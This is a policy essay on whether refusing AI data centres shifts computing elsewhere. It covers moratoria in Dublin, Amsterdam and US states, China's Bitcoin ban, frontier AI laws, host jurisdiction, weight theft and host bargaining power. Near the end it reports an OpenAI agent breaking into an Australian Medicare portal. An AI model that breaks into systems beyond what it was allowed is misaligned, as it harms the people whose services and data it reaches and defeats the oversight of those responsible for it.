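From 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect refused new data-centre connections around Dublin because it was worried about the electricity supply. The freeze ended in December 2025, and new sites must now have their own power generation on site (CNA, 2026).

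Data centres nevertheless kept taking more of Ireland's electricity. Their share was 14 percent in 2021, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, and 23 percent last year, according to the figure Thorne and colleagues use. Companies filled buildings that already had connections and finished others for which they had signed contracts before the freeze. The same thing happened in Singapore, again because a halt on new approvals leaves old ones in place. A government that wants to reduce computing within two or three years has to stop projects that already have permission, as Sanders's bill would by halting construction and upgrades.

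It is much harder to say where the projects Dublin refused went. Any that moved to Frankfurt or Madrid stayed under the EU's AI rules, unlike any that moved to London. Low prices or new customers in those cities could have attracted them even without the freeze in Dublin. The requirement that replaced the freeze may also cause delays, because gas turbines are scarce. A company that already has turbines on order could now build in Dublin sooner than one that doesn't.

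Amsterdam, like Singapore, paused new data centres in 2019. Amsterdam's pause lasted a year, and in April 2025 the city barred new data centres and expansions until at least 2030. That ban applies only within the city, but since 2022 the Dutch government has also limited very large data centres to two places in the country. In January 2026, Microsoft got around the national rule without going abroad by winning approval for a project of three towers, each below the size limit.

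Splitting a project into smaller parts is cheaper than moving it, and any rule with a size limit encourages developers to do this unless it counts neighbouring buildings as one site. When they split a project, nearly all the computing is still built in the same country under the same AI rules, so the restriction neither reduces risk nor moves it abroad.

### American states in 2026

New York became the first US state to enact a full moratorium in July 2026. For a year, its environmental agency will issue no new discretionary permits for data centres that use 50 MW or more, while officials write standards for their environmental effects. After that year, the measure does not restrict which AI models a company can build or run, provided the company meets those standards.

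Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed an 18-month halt on data centres above 20 MW, with votes from both parties, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said she supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exception for a project in the town of Jay. Her objection shows how a general moratorium can conflict with the interests of a single town. Comparing New York, which paused, with Maine, which didn't, would reveal little because Maine attracts so few large data centres.

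ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future* also lists Texas among the states that have issued orders against new construction, without describing the order's scope or length. A broad halt in Texas would matter more than one in New York, because Texas is one of the easier states to build in and an obvious place to move a project that another state has refused. If the Texas order covers only some regions or kinds of connection, developers could still move within the state.

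The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes the best-known American relocation so far, in which a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, moved a short distance across the state line to Mississippi. It cites a news report about a $20 billion data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI planned there. The institute, which campaigns for a national halt, points out that the same people still breathe the same air. The move changes even less for AI safety, since the company and the federal law stay the same.

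The Memphis case is also weak evidence of displacement. Residents objected to xAI's Colossus data centre, but there was no ban, and the company has kept it in the city. xAI may have chosen the Mississippi site for its next data centre simply because it could get land and power there.

These moratoria are only months old, and a data centre takes about two years to build in the United States, so a refused project could hardly have opened elsewhere yet. Industry claims about relocation are therefore forecasts. Dan Ye, who lectures on AI, told ITPro that sustained political pressure would push data centres to Canada, or even China. Canada is plausible because it ranks near the top of both models of good sites, but American export rules make China an unlikely destination for the best chips. Most companies also have little reason to leave the United States if they can still choose among dozens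 of states.

Arif Gasilov, an energy consultant, told ITPro that the real delay comes from queues to connect to the grid, and that many sites are not expected to open until 2027 or 2028. If he is right, some of the projects New York has halted would have been waiting for power anyway, so a one-year pause would delay them by less than a year.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The best measurements of specialised chips moving between countries come from Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners use these chips to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays whoever guesses right. Because the results are public, anyone can estimate how much computing the whole network does each day, but no such public measure exists for AI.

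In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and by late June several provinces had ordered miners to shut down. China had about 46 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in April, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The computing rate of Bitcoin miners worldwide fell from about 180 million trillion guesses a second in mid-May to roughly half that in early July, then returned to its mid-May level by December.

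If the fall and the recovery were both roughly linear over seven months, the world lost about three and a half months of output from the machines that had stopped. For chips with a five-year life, that is about 6 percent of their total output, equivalent to a leakage rate of 0.94. The true loss was probably larger, because the network would have kept growing without the ban. Some of the recovery came from new machines rather than displaced ones. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between July and November, which made more machines worth buying.

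Fairly little mining had moved from China to other countries by August 2021. The best-known figures show the American share of mining rising from about 17 to 35 percent between April and August, Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 and Russia's from 7 to 11. But almost half the world's machines had stopped, which would nearly double every other country's share even if no machine moved. With China removed and nothing else changed, the American share would have been 31 percent, Kazakhstan's 15 and Russia's 13. Most of the growth in American mining came over the following months, when the world total recovered and the United States kept more than a third of it.

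Some of the chips never left China. Cambridge recorded no mining there in July and August 2021, but more than a fifth of the world's total in September and about the same in January 2022. Its researchers concluded that miners had kept operating in secret and had at first hidden their locations. The researchers locate miners by internet address, using data from some of the pools in which miners work together, so disguised addresses can mislead them. So a ban can fail inside the country that imposes it. An owner couldn't hide a large AI campus in the same way, but might find a loophole, as Microsoft did in the Netherlands.

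The electricity became dirtier. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries et al., 2022) estimated that renewable sources supplied about 42 percent of the network's power in 2020 and 25 percent in August 2021. Miners lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and a larger share of mining ran on Kazakh coal and American gas. The carbon released per unit of electricity rose by about 17 percent. These estimates apply regional averages to Cambridge's map, so they miss any mining that continued in China on hydropower. Even so, they are the best evidence from these cases that a refusal can leave the remaining activity in places with a worse record, at least on pollution.

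Cryptocurrency miners can move far more easily than AI data centres. A mining machine works alone, needs only a slow internet connection and can run in a shipping container with fans. It has no nearby users waiting for answers, and if the power fails for an hour, its owner loses only an hour's income. AI chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly over very fast links. The newest ones need liquid cooling and a building designed for their weight and heat, with a steady supply of hundreds of megawatts. The chips are easy to pack, but getting another suitable building may take years.

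Miners also had an unusually strong reason to hurry. The network pays out about the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when half of them stopped, the rest each earned about twice as much, and miners who reconnected quickly shared in the gain. A shortage of AI computing also raises rental prices, but less automatically. Seven months is therefore closer to the shortest time in which chips might reappear after a large refusal than to the usual time. After a smaller refusal, chips could reappear sooner if their owner had a finished building waiting.

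Leakage is harder to measure for data centres than for Bitcoin mining, whose world total fell and then recovered. Demand for data centres was rising throughout, and AI compute has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world total rises after any refusal, whether all or none of the refused computing is built elsewhere. Johor, Frankfurt and Texas would probably have grown anyway. Measuring leakage would require knowing how much they would have built if Singapore, Dublin or New York had allowed the data centres, and none of these cases can show that.

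### Refusals that spread

A refusal might also persuade other places to refuse. CNA's July 2026 list had one American state with a moratorium in force, New York, and one city where residents had voted for a permanent ban, Monterey Park in California. Gasilov reports that the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals in one week of September. By then more than half of Maryland's 24 counties had moratoria, and he says they copied one another.

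Several governors could have reached similar decisions without New York's example, because electricity bills rose in many states in the same year and politicians everywhere were preparing for the same midterm elections. Maryland is better evidence of copying. County officials often borrow the text of a neighbour's rule, and a county that does nothing while its neighbours refuse can expect to receive the projects they turned away. If developers do move next door, this leakage gives the people there a motive to refuse as well.

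Something similar is happening in Johor, which introduced restrictions after its data-centre industry had grown. Residents of Iskandar Puteri protested in February 2026 against a 300 MW complex near their homes. Johor no longer approves the types of data centre that use the most water, and the property firm Savills reports that more developers are asking about Thailand. According to Knight Frank, 0.7 percent of rental data-centre space in Johor is empty, compared with 23.3 percent in Bangkok and 20.5 percent in Jakarta. Much of the empty space in Bangkok and Jakarta may be too small or have too little power for the newest AI chips.

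Malaysia is still open to AI, however. CNA's *Malaysia's curb on non-AI data centres seen as 'strategic throttle'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government had been rejecting applications for data centres unrelated to AI for about two years. A country short of power may refuse other computing to make room for AI. It would therefore be a mistake to count Malaysia's restriction as a barrier to AI chips.

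Restrictions can also end or never take effect. Dublin's freeze is over, Singapore is allocating data centre capacity again, and Maine's moratorium never began. Refusals can reduce the world's computing capacity only if they overlap in time and cover enough of the good sites.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculated that a one-year moratorium on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by hours, the technology executive Nicholas Nadeau told ITPro. Narayanan reasoned that each year new capacity adds only about a quarter to the total, while the computing needed for a given ability falls several-fold. He also reasoned that developers build blocked data centres elsewhere.

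His result doesn't depend on the rebuilding. Suppose that a state would have received 1 percent of the year's new capacity and that none of it is built elsewhere. Suppose also that capacity grows by a quarter that year, efficiency triples, and progress depends on the product of the two. At the end of the year the world has 0.2 percent less computing capacity than it would have had, and at that rate of progress it makes up the difference in about 13 hours. If capacity grows 3.3-fold instead, the delay is about 27 hours.

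The same calculation gives a very different result for a national halt. If the United States refused its 78 percent of new AI computing power for a year and none of it was built elsewhere, the delay would be about seven weeks at Narayanan's growth rate and about four months at the faster one. The delay would be shorter if other countries built some of that computing power. A long shortage would probably also slow gains in efficiency, because researchers need chips to discover more efficient methods, and this would make the delay longer than calculated here.

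## Which safeguards depend on where the chips are

Whether the Gulf or Malaysia is careful enough matters to Egan's argument only if a model is less protected when its chips are there. That depends on how lawmakers write their rules. Several new American laws on advanced AI apply to the company that trained the model, and the European Union's law applies to whoever sells it in Europe, so a company can't escape either by putting its chips in another country. But some protections, such as guards, inspectors and courts, do depend on where the data centre is.

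### Laws that apply to the developer

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in three months. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Neither the definitions nor these duties depend on where the chips are, so a Californian lab has the same obligations to the state whether it trains in Texas, Sydney or Abu Dhabi.

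The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else, so a lab with customers in New York has to comply wherever its chips are. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

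Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement in New York. The Act requires the statement to include details such as owners, offices and contacts, but not data centres, though the state office that receives it can ask for more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models have no duties under the Act. Such a company would therefore have no duties under it whether its data centre was in Australia or the United Arab Emirates.

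Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it too should apply to developers wherever their chips are. It adds a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Location could affect the audit in practice, because an auditor can read a company's safety plan remotely, but someone has to visit a data centre to check its physical security, and the host government decides who gets a visa.

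These laws are the same everywhere partly because they require little. California and New York define a critical safety incident so narrowly that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In New York and Illinois, the largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that opening one 100 MW data centre six months late costs its owner $353 million. Weak rules that apply in both places leave the risk high in both without making one worse than the other.

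Congress could also remove the duties that state laws place on American labs. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill in June 2026 that would freeze state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the freeze. If Congress froze the state laws without replacing them, American labs would lose those duties wherever their chips were, whether in Sydney or Abu Dhabi. More of the remaining protection would then come from the host country, so location would matter more.

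### Laws that apply to the seller

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where a model is sold. Article 2 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 55 also requires them to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattack. If a lab runs a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Paris, European law therefore applies to the security of the Abu Dhabi building. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which for a large lab is far more than any fine New York can impose. It would be harder for the Commission to send inspectors to Abu Dhabi than to fine the developer.

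The Act has less effect before a model reaches the market, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. A lab that plans to sell in Europe still has to prepare before then, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations. But a lab that keeps a model for its own researchers and never offers it to Europeans may have no obligations to the EU. New York's Act has a similar gap for models that a lab develops and uses entirely outside the state.

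This gap matters because Egan's case is mostly about training. A lab could spend months training a dangerous model in a country that requires nothing, and during that time only the developer laws would apply. California at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use. A host country could require much more, because the data centre is on its territory.

### Who hosts the chips and who controls them

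Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins give the best argument that the host country matters, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Any state, large or small, can enforce its laws on its own territory, but other states may object if it tries to enforce them abroad. A host could therefore require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before allowing training to start. The paper presents this as a possibility, and its one example of an existing rule is milder. Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

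To see which countries could do this, the researchers listed the cloud regions of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres near one city, and customers choose which region runs their work. They checked which Nvidia chips each region offered and interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy and research to help explain the pattern.

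Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips, and almost half of those were in the United States and China. Besides those two, 15 countries had chips suited to training advanced models, a group the researchers call the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only older chips better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world, the Compute Desert, had no AI chips in the public clouds they studied.

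Australia belonged to the Compute North, with AI chips in three of its nine regions. The UAE had no AI chips in any of its three regions, so it was part of the Desert. Less than three years later, the UAE came first in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, while Australia had no publicly known large AI cluster. The market has changed, but the census also measured something different from the ranking. It counted regions instead of chips, so one rack of old processors in Sydney counted as much as a hall full of them. It also left out Google's own chips and the private clusters that companies build for themselves.

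Another government can also claim authority over chips that a country hosts, because countries can make laws for their own companies abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American investigators obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds in any country. The operator's nationality may therefore matter as much as the data centre's location.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* uses public sources to list 775 data-centre projects outside the United States as of late 2024. The projects were in 123 countries and represented $360 billion of investment, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects described as AI projects, the American-operated share of investment was 56 percent.

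The paper combines these shares with Synergy's estimate that 54 percent of the world's compute is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the US government has a legal claim over about 76 percent of the total. For AI data centres, the same method gives 80 percent. With the more recent estimate that the United States received 78 percent of new AI computing power in early 2026, the result is about 90 percent, provided that American companies still run the same share of what other countries install.

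These numbers are rough because the list includes unbuilt projects, public information about China is scarce, and no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the value. The paper puts foreign companies' share at 53 percent, but it seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49 percent.

A legal claim is also weaker than control. The authors think operators could keep records for a government, check what AI companies tell it and enforce its rules. But the government has to pass a law giving them these jobs, and the host country has to tolerate it.

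These studies suggest that the leakage argument depends on who operates the data centre as well as which country it is in. If an American cloud company loses a site in Australia and builds in Abu Dhabi instead, Washington keeps its claim to jurisdiction. It may lose that claim if the chips go to a local company in Malaysia, even if they do the same work.

### The same model in Sydney and Abu Dhabi

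Suppose a large San Francisco AI lab trains a model in a data centre it runs, then sells access to customers in New York, Chicago and Paris. It can use the same chips in Sydney or Abu Dhabi.

| Protection | Sydney | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety plan, risk summaries and incident reports | Apply | Apply |
| New York's 72-hour incident reports, from 2027 | Apply | Apply |
| Illinois's independent audit, from 2028 | Applies | Applies |
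| EU testing, reporting and security duties | Apply once Europeans can buy the model | Apply once Europeans can buy the model |
| US warrants for the lab's data | Apply, and Australia has an agreement with the US on such orders | Apply, but may conflict with Emirati law |
| Safety duties for labs that train in Australia | Under discussion | Would not apply |
| Power to enter the building, seize equipment or cut the electricity | Australian authorities | Emirati authorities |
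| Orders to hand over files or help an intelligence agency | Australian law | Emirati law |
| Protection from military attack | Far from any current war | Within range of Iran, which has already hit data centres there |
| Planning, water and energy rules (not AI safeguards) | Those of New South Wales | Those of Abu Dhabi |

Moving a lab's chips from Sydney to Abu Dhabi today would change who can enter the building and what the local government can make the lab do. It would not free the lab from an Australian duty to test its model, because Australia has not yet passed a law requiring such tests.

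Australia's coming legislation could change this, depending on how parliament words it. If the law covers only labs that train in Australia, a lab can avoid it by training in Abu Dhabi, and Egan's second premise becomes more plausible. If it covers every lab that sells to Australians, as the EU's law covers those that sell to Europeans, a lab has the same duties wherever it trains once its model is on sale. Australia would still need a rule for the training stage if it wanted to see dangerous models before their release.

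Critical-infrastructure law may not protect every AI data centre. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the government intervene when a serious cyberattack hits an important data centre. But it mainly covers data centres that store or process data for governments and for essential services such as banks and power companies. It might not cover a campus where a lab only trains its own models, even though many people would consider that campus more dangerous than a bank's server room.

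Some protections could even be stricter in Abu Dhabi than in a close US ally, because the US government can attach security conditions to chips it licenses for the Gulf and has less reason to demand them from an ally.

### Theft and access by the host government

A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a portable drive. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without usage limits, monitoring or incident reports. One theft can therefore undo protections that the developer has to provide everywhere else.

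Hackers can attack over the internet from anywhere, so moving a data centre does little to stop them. Location matters more for attacks by people who can get inside. Staff, guards and contractors work near the machines, and the local intelligence service can recruit or threaten them. The local police decide how seriously to investigate such attacks. A lab can send its own security team, but it has to obey local law.

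Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which examines these risks from Washington's point of view, warns that an intruder might steal weights, sabotage equipment or gain secret access and manipulate the AI. It adds that a host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies have laws that don't always suit the United States. In Australia, for example, police and intelligence agencies have been able since 2018 to order technology companies to help them get at encrypted communications. A company in Sydney can fight an order in independent courts, but critics of the UAE doubt that it could do so there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about Gulf governments' ties to China.

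The paper is the first in a nine-month project funded by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and it mostly sets out questions. It also covers dangers to the United States, which aren't always dangers from AI. A missile that destroyed an American cluster in the Gulf would endanger the people inside and harm the United States, but it would also leave less compute to worry about for someone who fears powerful AI. Theft and secret access can increase the danger from AI, because they can put a powerful model in the hands of people who take less care with it.

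The risk of theft also doesn't grow in step with the number of chips. A lab needs a full copy of the weights at every site where it runs a model. If it already serves Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi, a thief there can copy the model whether or not Australia accepts a new data centre. A refusal makes theft much easier only if it leads the lab to put a copy in a badly protected place for the first time, or to train a model there that it would otherwise have kept in Sydney.

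The earlier condition for when refusal does harm can take this into account. Let *f* be the share of a chip's risk that depends on the site, through theft or pressure from the host, and suppose this part is *m* times as high in a less careful country. The rest of the risk depends on the developer and stays the same. The chip's total risk there is then

*k* = 1 + *f* × (*m* − 1)

times its risk in the country that refused it. If a fifth of the risk depends on the site and that part triples, the total rises by 40 percent.

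With the small host's leakage rate of 0.83, and a tenth of the reappearing compute going to less careful countries, refusal does harm only if *k* is at least about three. If *f* is 0.2, the site-dependent risk has to be about eleven times as high. With the same *f* but 40 percent of the compute going to those countries, it has to be only about 3.6 times as high.

If chipmakers have sold out and leakage is complete, any increase in risk makes the refusal harmful, but the harm may be small. With *f* at 0.2, *m* at 3 and a tenth of the chips going to less careful countries, the refused chips carry 4 percent more risk than they would have at home. Nobody has measured *f*. People will choose a low value if they think the main danger is a lab losing control of its own model, which can happen in any building, and a high one if they worry most about a hostile government stealing the model.

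### Whether strict rules drive companies away

If a country adds safeguards for the data centres it hosts, companies may build them elsewhere. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It also told the British government, in a consultation on copyright, that companies choose where to train partly by how easy it is to comply with the rules.

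In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that well-designed rules rarely impose the heavy costs that companies predict. He points out that China, the rival that supposedly benefits when other countries regulate, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and labour rules, and much less on its digital regulation.

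Much of Abiri's evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision, and he cites figures showing that this cut approval times by 40 percent. Companies that completed the trials received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though some of that difference is probably because companies that pass a regulator's trial are likely to be better investments anyway. As early evidence on AI rules, he cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do most to help a market grow, but they were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

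His examples also include delays. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, though he says most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The US drug regulator used to take a median of 26.6 months to review a new medicine. In the decade to 2022, after Congress had let it charge drug companies fees and set it deadlines, the median was 9.9 months. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that America's Dodd-Frank Act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

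This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule cripples an industry, but it doesn't show whether a lab would choose another country for its next campus, because none of these cases follows a company deciding where to build. Developer and market laws give a lab no reason to move its chips, since they apply wherever the chips are. Companies do complain about these laws, and Reuters reported in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU over the AI Act, but OpenAI still sells ChatGPT there. Leaving would have meant giving up its European customers, whom a lab can keep if it only moves a training campus.

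For rules at the site, delays probably matter more than paperwork. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a safety review that delays a 100 MW American site by six months costs about 3.5 percent of the site's value, which is as large as the UAE's whole lead over the United States. Paperwork costs far less. If a lab spent $20 million a year on compliance for twelve years, the present value would be about $170 million, or less than 0.2 percent of the value of a 1 GW campus in the same model. A host worried about driving labs away could do its checks during construction and require that they be finished before training starts.

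### Harm from AI that a country does not host

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia hosts little AI computing, so the chips running the agent were very probably in another country.

The break-in supports Egan's warning about opting out, but hosting data centres would not have protected the portal either, since the agent could have reached it over the internet just as easily from a building in Sydney. Hosting would have helped the investigation only if OpenAI had run that agent in Australia, because Australian police could then have seized the computers and searched the logs without asking another government.

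California's SB 53 was already in force, but it would not necessarily have helped. A break-in like this is unlikely to qualify as a critical safety incident under the law unless someone died or was injured, or the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. Even if it did qualify, OpenAI would report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets that office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments.

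Australia could require any lab whose AI harms Australians to report the incident to the Australian government, even if the lab has no chips in the country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* explains that, under international law, a state may claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. A data centre in Sydney would give the government something to seize if OpenAI ignored the rule, but so would OpenAI's revenue from Australian customers.

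## When a host country has bargaining power

A government can shut down or seize a data centre on its territory, and Egan hopes that Australia could use this power to influence the labs. A government's bargaining power is weaker before construction, when the company can still choose another country, than afterwards, when the company has buildings, power lines and chips that it would not want to abandon.

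### The most a host can ask for

Let *V_H* be what a data centre is worth to its owner in the host country if the host asks for nothing, and *V_A* what it is worth at the company's next-best site. If the host's terms cost the company *T*, the company accepts them only if

*T* < *V_H* − *V_A*.

Suppose the next-best site is just as good but opens a year later. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data centre $543 million in today's money, so that is the most the host can ask for. At the model's discount rate of 6 percent, this is equivalent to yearly payments of $65 million over the model's twelve years. Dividing $543 million by twelve gives only about $45 million a year, which is too low because later payments are worth less in today's money.

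| Extra wait at the next-best site | Most the host can ask for | As twelve equal yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $178 million | $21 million |
| Six months | $353 million | $42 million |
| A year | $543 million | $65 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $105 million |

All these sums would be roughly ten times as large for a 1 GW campus. The shorter waits are probably more realistic for a company that has already applied for permits in several places.

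A host will rarely get the most a company would pay, because at that price the company might as well build elsewhere. The company also knows far more than the government about its next-best site, and has a strong incentive to overstate how good that site is. A government that wants the data centre should therefore ask for much less than it thinks the company would pay.

The limit can also be zero. Australia is not among the top five countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, so by their numbers a company with a free choice would build elsewhere even if Australia asked for nothing. It would pick Australia only if the better sites were full, or if Australia had something the model leaves out, such as room for a 5 GW campus. Australia's bargaining power therefore depends on a shortage of good sites in other countries, whereas Egan's claim about leakage holds only if good sites are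 available there. For an ordinary 100 MW data centre, the evidence that chips are scarcer than sites suggests that Australia can't ask for much. It may be able to ask for more from a lab that wants several gigawatts in one place.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast-track approval for data centres that meet a government's conditions. They expect governments that can really shorten the wait to have a lot of freedom in the bargains they strike. But a company compares a host's wait with the wait in other countries, not with the host's previous wait. If Australia cuts its wait from three years to two, and Canada's is already two, Australia has matched Canada but has no advantage over it to bargain with.

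### What safeguards would cost

Some of the terms a host country is likely to set would cost a developer little compared with its investment in a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated that the European Parliament's draft rules would cost the developer of a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁶ calculations about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the investment in the model. Of this, €410,000 paid for outside evaluation and the rest for internal evaluation and paperwork.

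The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had an incentive to estimate a low cost for them. It did make some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation for any model that fails its first. But it had no market price to use, because universities and non-profits were doing most outside evaluations at the time. The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would probably cost more, because auditors would see confidential information and examine a company's security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally.

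A host may be able to require independent audits without using up much of its bargaining power, because large developers will need them in Illinois from 2028 anyway. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that AI regulation may be moving towards outside checks more generally. If Australia accepted the Illinois audit, the lab would face almost no extra cost.

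The best cost estimates for security and incident reports come from the British government. The technology department's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (DSIT, 2025), estimates that bringing 64 data-centre organisations under cyber-security rules would cost £149 million over ten years (range £118 million to £214 million), or about £230,000 a year each. It counts incident reporting separately, at £201 million for 1,991 organisations in many industries, or about £10,000 a year each. An organisation would have to send a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, according to TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A data-centre operator would also have to tell customers likely to be harmed.

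If a lab trained one model a year in a data centre under these rules, the two sets of costs would total roughly $2 million a year. The company would pay up to $65 million a year to open a 100 MW site a year sooner, so the terms would still be worth accepting if the actual costs were thirty times these estimates. If the next-best site would open only three months later, the terms would still be worth accepting at ten times the estimates.

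The British figures leave out some expensive measures a host might want. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the bill covers the operator's own networks and systems, so it doesn't require anyone to test the AI that a tenant runs there. Ordinary data-centre security also isn't enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from obtaining a model's weights, and protection that strong could cost far more than £230,000 a year. Inspection is cheap only if it doesn't delay the data centre's opening.

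### Why a company might refuse cheap terms

A company may turn down a cheap request because other countries could then make the same one. Egan explained in The Strategist why AI companies won't simply buy licences to train on Australian books, music and journalism. They could afford the licences, but buying them would concede that a market for training data exists. Opponents could use that concession against them in the United States, where the companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Egan's statement that companies "seem unwilling to take that risk" is an impression rather than evidence, but her reasoning is sound.

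A term can therefore cost a company much more than its price in one country. Suppose a licence would cost $20 million over the life of a data centre. If buying it raises the chance of a $10 billion worldwide bill by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $1.02 billion. The company would refuse the term even if accepting it would avoid a year's delay.

This objection is weaker for audits and incident reports. Illinois and the EU have already set the precedent, and a lab that agrees to an audit in Australia concedes nothing that an American court could use. If twenty countries each demanded their own version of The Future Society's €1.4 million package, it would cost €28 million per model, which a leading lab could afford.

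The concern about setting a precedent is much stronger when a government wants to see a lab's secrets or have the power to stop a training run. If twenty governments had access to the same secrets, they could leak from twenty more places. Governments with the power to stop training could each use it for their own reasons, and no company can estimate that cost in advance. A company might well refuse to be the first to agree, even if it trusted the country asking.

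A host can sometimes get what it wants in a form that is harder for other countries to copy. Egan suggests that AI companies pay into a fund for the creative industry, outside copyright law. Artists would receive money without the companies having to admit that they needed a licence. Similarly, if Australia accepted an audit done for Illinois, the lab would not be giving Australia a new right, but Australia would have no say over what the auditors examine.

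### After the company has built

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a deal between a foreign company and a host government becomes outdated once the company has invested. He called this the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the company can at first choose among several countries, so the government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, for example, it can't move the mine and will keep it running as long as income covers the running costs. The government sees profits leave the country while local firms learn to do the same work. Eventually it demands higher taxes or new conditions, or takes the mine.

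The theory fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but even then some companies could defend themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs out, cancelling new projects and getting the US government's support.

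The theory fitted manufacturing less well. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin tested it on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power did explain the terms that companies got, but it had no built-in tendency to shift to the host, unlike in mining and oil. The review by Eden and colleagues also describes foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government had the most bargaining power before they entered the market. The companies gained power once they had close ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the government still wanted their next technology.

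Only part of a data centre can be moved to another country. Suppose a 1 GW campus costs $40 billion. About three quarters of that, or $30 billion, pays for chips and other computing equipment, which could be flown out. The other $10 billion pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment, most of which would have to stay.

How well the host can hold on to the company then depends on how scarce powered sites are in other countries, though leaving is expensive either way. If there are plenty, the company can move its chips easily but will struggle to sell the empty buildings. If they are scarce, it can sell the buildings for a good price but has nowhere to put the chips. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for AI chips will find customers, whatever the power costs.

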